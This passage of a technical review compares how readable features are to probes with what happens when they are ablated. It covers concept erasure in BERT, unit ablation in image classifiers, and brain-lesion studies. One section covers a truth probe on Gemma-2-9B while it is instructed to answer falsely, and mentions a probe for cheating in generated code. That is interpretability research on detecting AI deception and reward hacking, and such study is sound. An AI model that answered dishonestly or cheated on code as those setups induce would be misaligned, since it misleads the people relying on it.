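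The Dyck results are harder to interpret because the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in every case, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 is destructive too. The comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.829 from removing the probe directions and 0.038 from removing random ones. The LSTM lost 0.571 and 0.281, which is much weaker evidence.

Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768-dimensional activations. Even when up to 256 directions could be removed, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their performance, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces were removed. Jiang treats these losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure, which is valid only if the removed directions contained nothing else the models needed.

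One small Mamba network trained on Parity gave the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514, barely above guessing, yet the network performed as well as before. Parity must still have been in the ablated activation, in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect, because the ablation was again at the last layer, after which no information can arrive from other tokens. The unchanged performance therefore doesn't show that the parity information was present but unused.

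Larger models show the same gap between frozen and retrained probes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the language of a maths problem from the activations of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated a ten-dimensional "language subspace" from average activations in eleven languages and projected it out. At the layers they singled out, the accuracy of a frozen probe, trained before the projection, fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three models but was still 94.6% in the fourth. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in all four.

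### More precise erasure

To stop linear probes from predicting a property with k values, one has to remove at most k − 1 directions, so a property with two values needs only one. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. In the example h = (y, y), the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and removing the direction between them makes them equal.

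By this standard, removing 66 to 100 directions to erase parity is excessive. Jiang's tests with random subspaces show that the networks can still work after losing that many arbitrary directions, but they don't show that the chosen directions carried only parity. The theorem also helps to explain the language result. Ten directions can be enough to equalise eleven means, but Punglia and colleagues estimated their subspace on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, where the languages evidently also differed along other directions.

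Mean projection removes the directions between class means. When *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with INLP on gender in word vectors, a single projection gave similar protection against linear probes to 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* goes further and finds the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the class means equal:

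h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared all three methods on BERT. They erased each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The intact model scored 94.1%.

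| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After equally many random projections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

INLP left little of the vector intact because it made 779 projections on only 768 numbers. Random projections did even more harm, so the collapse in performance is not evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations. The other two methods do provide such evidence, but one caused a loss of about 15 percentage points and the other about 7, so the measured effect depends partly on the erasure method.

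A nonlinear probe can distinguish two classes even when their means are equal. Suppose one entry of a vector is +1 or −1, equally often, for plural nouns and always 0 for singular ones. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe learns nothing from the entry, but its absolute value gives the answer every time. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0%. Newer methods, such as the one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), are designed to block nonlinear probes as well. Jiang warns that protection against one kind of nonlinear probe may not work against another.

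### What else the ablation changes

Stronger erasure tends to remove other information too, because properties overlap. If plural subjects often appear near other plural nouns, an activation that keeps everything about the nearby nouns also keeps some information about the subject. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this by making one variable increasingly dependent on the erased property. That variable became steadily harder to recover, while unrelated variables stayed almost perfectly readable. It is possible to choose which overlap to protect. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the SPLINCE method prevents linear probes from finding the property while preserving the activation's covariance with the task label.

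In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both sides of the trade-off, which they call completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, as they use the term, is how little it disturbs other properties. They intervened on the subject's grammatical number in BERT and used separate probes to check the subject and a nearby distracting noun. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same kind of probe directions to push the activation towards the opposite grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72.

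Canby and colleagues conclude that changing a property to another value is more reliable than removing it. They suggest this is because every English noun has grammatical number. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a possible sentence, but an activation with number erased doesn't correspond to any sentence.

Their completeness scores for removal may be too low, though, because they did not refit their probes after the intervention. Perfect completeness requires the probe to give singular and plural equal probability on every erased activation. Suppose a frozen probe gave plural 99% probability every time. Its output would carry no information about the original noun, but the completeness score would be 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02. A frozen probe can therefore make erasure look either less or more complete than it is.

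An unnatural activation can also change how the rest of the network behaves. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations outside their normal range. They illustrate the danger with a circuit that answers A when the total activity of three units is above zero, and B otherwise. The third unit is always inactive on normal inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, as a researcher might expect. But the answer changes because only the third unit becomes active, which is a route the circuit never normally uses.

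The same thing can happen when an ablation makes a network fail. Activations outside the normal range are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but that is hard to guarantee. Grant and colleagues also show that a change with no effect in one context can alter the output in another.

### Selective damage

Suppose removing head A lowers a model's accuracy on verb agreement from 95% to 60% but leaves arithmetic at 94%. Head A might matter specifically for agreement, or agreement might be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect it first. If removing head B harms arithmetic but not agreement, differences in fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have long used it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

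A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, cite simulations from 1993 in which graded damage produced double dissociations in networks without separate modules. They looked for selective language problems, like those in aphasia (a loss of language ability after brain damage), in five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix at a time, then had another language model check the outputs for 21 symptoms, such as made-up words or unclear meaning.

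Damage to MLPs caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. This difference persisted when Roll and colleagues compared cases with a similar total number of symptoms, so it wasn't just due to heavier damage. It also persisted when they replaced weights with their averages instead of zeros.

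This is good evidence that the two mechanisms contribute differently, but it is far from a clean double dissociation. "Meaning unclear", the symptom most distinctive of MLP damage, was only 2.2 percentage points more common after MLP damage than across all the damaged outputs. Larger models were also harder to disrupt. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, possibly because other layers compensated.

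The resemblance to human aphasia was limited too. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of human samples and 43.4% of outputs. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of a stroke patient's brain damage from the patient's errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model. In 67% of picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence-completion conditions, the predicted location matched the real damage in patients with similar errors better than chance. But because the prediction model had learned from patients, almost any set of errors might pass this test if it were close to those of some patients. The result shows that damaged language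 models can make human-like errors, but it is little evidence about whether their parts are organised like a brain.

Comparisons between deficits also need a common scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated parts of language models to test whether comprehension and production would break down separately. It controlled for the overall severity of the damage, but still withdrew its index for individual parts because the index's value depended on how the two scores were scaled. Some contrasts between deficits also aren't dissociations. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows one model telling a fragmented Cinderella story after losing attention heads, and another telling a fluent but irrelevant one after the researchers added a direction to its activations. Because the models and interventions differ, this pair of examples can't show that two abilities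 can be impaired separately within one network.

### Checking the result

Refitting a probe takes little work and should come before any interpretation of the behavioural result. The probe and the ablation must act on the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. In Mamba, for example, the software returns a layer's own output separately from the running total of earlier layers, and the next layer receives their sum. A researcher who probes the running total and ablates the sum is working with two different vectors. It also helps to try a nonlinear probe and to report how much accuracy remains instead of declaring the property erased.

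A random control should match the ablation in size and preferably also in how much the activations vary along the removed directions. Jiang made this stricter comparison for single directions, and removing the random ones lowered performance by at most 0.004. The control can change the conclusion. In 22 of 24 layers of pretrained Mamba on Parity, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one.

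Testing performance on other tasks helps distinguish a specific loss from general damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased model the correct labels and checked whether its performance recovered. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only 87% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other things as well. This check is rather lenient, because the recovered accuracy of 97% exceeded the intact model's 94%, so the labels probably helped more than the erasure had hurt.

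Checking an ablation should also include reading the model's outputs, because a score can miss a change in what the model is doing. When Punglia and colleagues edited the language subspace of Qwen2.5-7B during generation, the setting with the highest accuracy raised its score on maths problems from 62.8% to 65.8%. However, the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Writing the prompt's worked examples and answer cue in Chinese, with no change to the activations, raised accuracy by a similar 3.4 points across nine other languages, and nearly all the answers were in the wrong language. The accuracy gain alone therefore does not show that language information had been interfering with reasoning.

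## Experiments that compared readability with the effect of removal

To find out whether the readable parts of a network are also the ones that matter, researchers have to measure both readability and the effect of removal for many parts of the same network, then compare the two. The first large comparisons used image classifiers and measured readability by selectivity.

### Selective units in image classifiers

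Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They scored each unit with the usual selectivity index, which compares its average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all other classes. They then set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

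Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

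The index measures selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, trucks and buses and get a low score, though "wheel" would be easy to read from it. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes. They did not test selectivity for features like wheels, and they warn that their findings might not extend to such features.

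Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of the damage from removing a unit. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

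For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes makes any unit look somewhat specialised, because with 200 test images per class, accuracy on some classes will drop by chance. But chance doesn't explain why removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

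Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked a different question, which was whether a network needs to develop selective units at all. They added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, penalising selectivity cut its average by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. In another network, trained on a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked that selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations of units.

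These findings are compatible with the result for the bed unit, because a network trained without selective units is a different network, and its success doesn't show that the original could do without the ones it had. Leavitt and Morcos make the converse point that ablation tests a part only in a network that learned to work with it. The importance of selectivity may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the selectivity of single neurons may distract from understanding how a network works, which goes too far if the question is how a particular trained network recognises bedrooms.

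### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared how well a probe could read properties of words from BERT with the effect of removing those properties. For each of six properties, they trained a linear probe on the last layer, erased the property there with INLP, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model got about 94% of words right.

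| Property | Guessing (%) | Probe (%) | Directions removed | Words right after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
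| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Six properties are far too few to establish Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for the task, even though the rank correlation they found was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.87). The result also depends on using raw accuracy. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table but is only 7 percentage points better than guessing. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing raises the correlation with the damage from removal to about 0.77, which is still not statistically significant with six properties. The damage is also not a clean measure of importance, because ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues decline to say which property matters more.

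The phrase-boundary results are better evidence than the correlation. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, and erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. But in this test, the word being predicted was included in BERT's input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Erasing the boundaries in the middle layers harmed predictions more than erasing them in the last layer, so BERT probably used most of this information before the last layer.

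Readability and effect also peaked at different depths. When the word was masked, erasing the 12-label part of speech hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Accuracy fell much more on determiners such as "the" (from 82.3% to 16.6%) than on nouns (from 42.9% to 34.3%). BERT began predicting nouns and verbs where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

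Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for the first three properties with INLP and two better erasure methods, mean projection and LEACE. With INLP, random removal did more harm than erasure for two of the properties, grammatical relation and the 45-label part of speech. For the 45-label part of speech, BERT got 4.9% of words right after 765 random projections and 14.6% after erasure. Mean projection and LEACE again gave evidence that BERT uses both properties, but the effects were smaller. After they removed 45 directions for the 45-label part of speech, BERT still got 65.4% or 71.0% of words right, depending on the method, compared with about 94% after random removal. For the 12-label version, the figures were 86.9% and 90.2%. BERT therefore appears to use part of speech, but erasing the 45-label version lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, rather than the 82 that Elazar and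 colleagues reported.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, and they could not get the data for the other three properties. They expected little from those properties because INLP had given no clear results for them. That expectation is reasonable for phrase boundaries, since a gentler method is unlikely to do damage that a harsher one didn't, but less so for named entities. There, the original erasure lowered performance by 10.9 points, and the random control lowered it by 1.4.

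### A truth probe taken apart

A probe can draw on many features at once, and the network may use only some of them. *Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, separated the used features from the unused ones for a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model read factual statements, for example about cities or inventors, and was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe read the activation at layer 20, just before the answer. It scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

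A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features rewrote each activation as approximately h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. If w is the probe's list of weights, then

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, their alignment with the probe, and again by the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The overlap between the two rankings was small but above chance. They shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give about 2 shared features in the top 200. Across all features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

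They then removed sets of features by subtracting Σ fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 of the shared features, those near the top of both rankings, flipped 13.0% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Removing features high on the probe's ranking but not on the model's flipped 6.1%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. In every case the model still answered "True" or "False".

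Removing the probe-only features has some effect, though less than removing the shared ones. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with flip rates of 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The random sets are a weak control because they match the others in number but not in activity. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random removes very little. The comparison between shared and probe-aligned features is more convincing, because the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe.

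A further comparison, averaged over five runs, complicates the paper's title:

| Features removed (16 each) | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the first set by training a mask to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible. This method accounts for both how active each feature is and how well it aligns with the probe, which together determine its contribution to w·h. The features it found affected both the probe and the model more than any other set did. Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as this set did. So the model used, to some extent, the information that this probe read.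 As the paper notes, the mismatch arose when the researchers judged the probe's features by direction alone. Judging them by gradients alone worked no better.

The role of the shared features is less clear. Removing 16 of them from 800 cases changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which the paper presents as a sign of directed control. But the model had originally answered "True" in 710 of the cases. The removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which is a much smaller imbalance. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the removal did not make the model more honest. Removing more features did not always change more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones removed had been pushing the answer the opposite way.

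These results come from one model, one layer and one task. The researchers tried the same method on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, and it failed at the first step because the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features then changed the probe's output on the reconstruction but hardly changed its output on the real activation. Anyone who decomposes a probe this way should first check that the reconstruction preserves its signal.

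### Circuits behind a probe and behind an answer

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced backwards from a probe. They used sparse features that stand in for a model's MLPs and followed which of them, through the layers, raised a given quantity. Researchers usually trace the score of the next token this way. Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a linear probe on the same prompt, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

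| Features removed | Toxicity probe's score | Next token changed (%) | Truth probe's score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| In the probe's trace only | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| In the token's trace only | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

For toxicity this is a double dissociation, though the design partly guarantees one, because the researchers chose each set of features to influence one quantity and be absent from the other's trace. The case is weaker for the truth probe, because removing its own features changed a quarter of the next tokens, and most of the probe's score depended on features that were also in the token's trace. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features did not change the probe's score.

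Checking only the next token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues "The platform...", after which a model may well predict "removed". Even if removing the toxicity features doesn't change that prediction, whether the model repeats the insult a few sentences later might still depend on them.

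### Readable information that the answers did not reflect

Some studies remove nothing from the model and still find a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model does. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, with the coordinates of lines and circles but not the relations between them. Linear probes classified the relation between two elements, such as "parallel" or "tangent", from eight options. The probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, where uniform guessing would score 0.125. The models' own answers to the same question scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for preferences for particular answers raised the models' range only to 0.14 to 0.38.

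The experiment doesn't test whether this is a large body of unused information. Liang and colleagues did not erase the relations and look for a change in the answers, and a model that already answers at chance has no room to get worse. They did corrupt one element and restore its original activation, but they measured the effect on the probe's prediction, which shows only that the information reaches the probe. Pushing activations towards "parallel" produced that answer in at most 7.0% of cases, no better than pushing them in random directions. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised the accuracy of their answers to between 0.64 and 0.70. The models may have learned to report what their activations already contained, but as Liang and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can also change the activations.

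The study of "latent thoughts" by Aswal and colleagues did include removal. Besides Coconut and the filler-token model, it tested CODI, another method that replaces written reasoning with internal vectors, and a version of Coconut whose training sometimes jumped between stages. The models were all versions of GPT-2 small, with a separate one for each task. These are their accuracies with and without the thoughts:

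| Model | Graph problems (%) | Without thoughts | Arithmetic (%) | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Earlier researchers had decoded intermediate results of arithmetic problems from CODI's thoughts and concluded that CODI used them as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues could also decode such results from the filler-token model's thoughts, and overall more often than from CODI's. But the filler-token model depended less on its thoughts, since removing them lowered its score by 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI.

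The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic with no thoughts, possibly because its training included stages at which it wrote out its steps in words and it fell back on doing so. A model trained only to write out its steps scored 41.9%.

On graph problems, the thoughts could affect the answer under unusual conditions. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive, Coconut and the filler-token model changed their answers much more often than when they amplified random directions. This doesn't show that the models relied on the thoughts when run normally.

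### Readable information that proved to be used

The two measures mostly agree in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025). Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers. In several tasks, the model's error barely moved for much of training and then fell suddenly. During the flat period, linear probes could already read some of the algorithm's intermediate quantities, which the researchers called "quiet features". One was the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to two or more.

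They removed a feature by shifting each activation along the probe's direction until the probe was undecided. The table gives the model's average error (cross-entropy loss) on new problems. An error of 0 means complete confidence in the right answer, and an even split between the right digit and one other gives 0.69.

| Task | Feature removed | Intact | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
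|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 digits | Carry | 0.0000 | 0.031 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 32 digits | Carry | 0.0000 | 0.030 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 64 digits | Carry | 0.0000 | 0.046 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 16 digits | Next digit of first number | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 32 digits | Next digit of first number | 0.0000 | 0.789 | 0.0000 |
| Addition, 64 digits | Next digit of first number | 0.0000 | 0.003 | 0.0000 |
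| Searching a graph | Queue of places to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

In 16-digit addition, removing the carry multiplied the error by about 40 million, but only because the intact error was below one in a billion. The resulting error was only around 0.03. A network with no access to the carry would have to guess nearly every digit of the sum, which would give an error close to 0.69, so this network must have kept or recomputed most of the information. This is expected given Jiang's experiments with refitted probes, since Naidu and colleagues removed only one direction per position. The result is still good evidence that the network used the carry, because removing random directions had almost no effect.

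The results for the next digit of the first number are more puzzling. Addition requires this digit, and probes could read it at all three lengths. Removing it had no effect in the 16-digit network, a small effect in the 64-digit network and a drastic effect in the 32-digit network. The error in the 32-digit network exceeded that of a coin toss, so the network must have been confidently wrong about some digits, and the ablation did more than withhold information. In 16-digit multiplication, removing the carry raised the error from 0.012 to 0.066, while removing the digit again had no effect. Naidu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 16-digit networks may have obtained the digit from another source, or they may not have used it where it was removed.

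Naidu and colleagues also conclude that the quiet features caused the later drop in error. The addition results don't show that learning the carry early caused the drop, because the networks tested had already mastered the task, with near-zero error when intact. The results show only that a finished network uses the carry.

### When the two measures agree

None of these studies sampled readable features at random, so their results can't be used to estimate how often removing a readable feature has an effect. Naidu and colleagues found that removing the decoded feature raised the error in eight of ten tests, but they had chosen quantities that a textbook algorithm for the task needs, in networks trained to do exactly that task. Elazar and colleagues took their six properties from linguistics, and removing four of them had a larger effect than random removal. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues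 reran INLP, that difference disappeared for grammatical relation and the 45-label part of speech, but it reappeared with mean projection and LEACE. A researcher who probed for the first letter of each word would presumably find effects less often in the same model.

Readability and the effect of removal agreed most often when the task was nearly impossible without the property and when the property was removed before the network had finished using it. Agreement also depended on which outputs the researchers measured. The bed unit appears unimportant when accuracy is averaged over 365 kinds of place but important when accuracy is measured on bedrooms alone, so a claim that a readable feature has no effect is supported only for the outputs that were measured.

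Readable features are better candidates for removal than features picked at random. In Gemma-2-9B, removing even the probe-only features flipped several times as many answers as removing random ones. But among readable features, the more readable ones were not reliably more important. In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective features tended to do less damage when removed. In BERT, the 12-label part of speech was easier to read than the 45-label version, but erasing it did less damage. A probe score can help a researcher decide which features to remove first, but it can't replace the removal experiment.

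## Why a lesion with no effect does not prove disuse

A network may use a readable feature even if removing that feature changes nothing. Another part of the network may supply the same information, or the task may not have required the feature. Neuroscientists have argued since 2016 over a result of this kind in the monkey brain.

### A brain area that tracks decisions

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a moving pattern and then looks at one of two targets to report which way the pattern moved. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of the brain, become steadily more or less active as the monkey watches. Their activity changes faster when the motion is stronger, so it looks like a running total of the evidence.

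Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT, an area that responds to visual motion. They measured how well single neurons predicted a monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same every time, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Silencing MT with the drug muscimol reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP the same way, in 21 sessions with two monkeys, reduced it by 3.7%, which could have been chance (p = 0.16).

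The drug worked. Electrodes beside the needle showed the neurons falling silent, and monkeys free to look at either of two remembered targets chose the one opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that the rest of the brain was compensating, but found no trend in performance within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and still found no clear change.

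This is good evidence against a large, lasting effect in this task. It doesn't exclude a small one, since the reported t-statistic implies that the true loss of sensitivity could be up to roughly 9%. Katz and colleagues also allow that other areas may do the same work in parallel, making LIP unnecessary. They placed a target, but never the moving pattern, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons serve.

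In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that silencing LIP impaired decisions. According to UChicago News, monkeys in their task looked towards a green spot if dots moved up and to the left, and towards a red spot if they moved the opposite way. The impairment was greatest when the dots, rather than the response targets, were in the affected part of the visual field. The earlier null result therefore applied to one arrangement of the task and did not show that LIP plays no part in such decisions.

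Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as either earlier study and followed the effect trial by trial. Two of their four monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials, all four were biased against the target opposite the silenced hemisphere. In most sessions the bias gradually shrank and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity".

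Jeurissen and colleagues think this explains the 2016 null result, but Katz and colleagues had looked for a fading effect and found none, even in 13 sessions where they tested the monkeys while the drug was still going in. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that neurons around the edge took over more quickly because less tissue was silenced, which is plausible but untested.

It is also unclear what the monkeys recovered. Two of them still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. A bias reduced the monkeys' rewards in the decision task but not in the treat test, so they may have learned to correct for a persistent bias without any other area taking over LIP's function. Jeurissen and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

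A bias also does not show that LIP adds up evidence. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a structure connected to LIP, slowed difficult decisions more than easy ones, as one would expect if the monkeys needed more evidence before committing to a choice. Silencing LIP, by contrast, had produced either a bias without this pattern or no effect.

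### When silencing does too much

Temporary silencing can also make a part look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a zebra finch brain area that sends input to HVC, which appears to generate the timing of the bird's song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, and these birds sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. But when the researchers temporarily silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the song broke down into babble like that of young birds.

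To find out why, they destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the songs were badly degraded. Over the next two or three days, both the song and HVC's activity pattern returned to their earlier form. HVC can evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input.

Rats showed the same discrepancy. Otchy and colleagues trained them to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex disrupted this skill. But ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, one of these rats performed as well as it had before the lesion. It had not practised in between, so relearning can't explain the recovery.

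Disrupting either LIP or Nif causes an early deficit that fades, but researchers interpret the two recoveries differently. Jeurissen and colleagues think other areas made up for what LIP normally contributes, while Otchy and colleagues think HVC never needed Nif for the adult song and only had to adjust to losing its input. Behaviour alone fits either account. Otchy and colleagues have the stronger case because they ruled out practice and recorded from the area downstream, whereas the monkeys recovered over hundreds of rewarded trials. Part of the monkeys' early bias could also have come from sudden disruption of areas that receive input from LIP. But that wouldn't easily explain why the bias was weaker in later sessions, since the researchers silenced LIP afresh in each one.

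An artificial network with fixed weights can't recover in this way, so every ablation acts like a sudden lesion, no matter how long the network runs afterward. The nearest equivalent to recovery is to replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage, instead of with zero. A researcher could also retrain the network after the ablation, but would then be studying a different network.

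### Silencing one side or both

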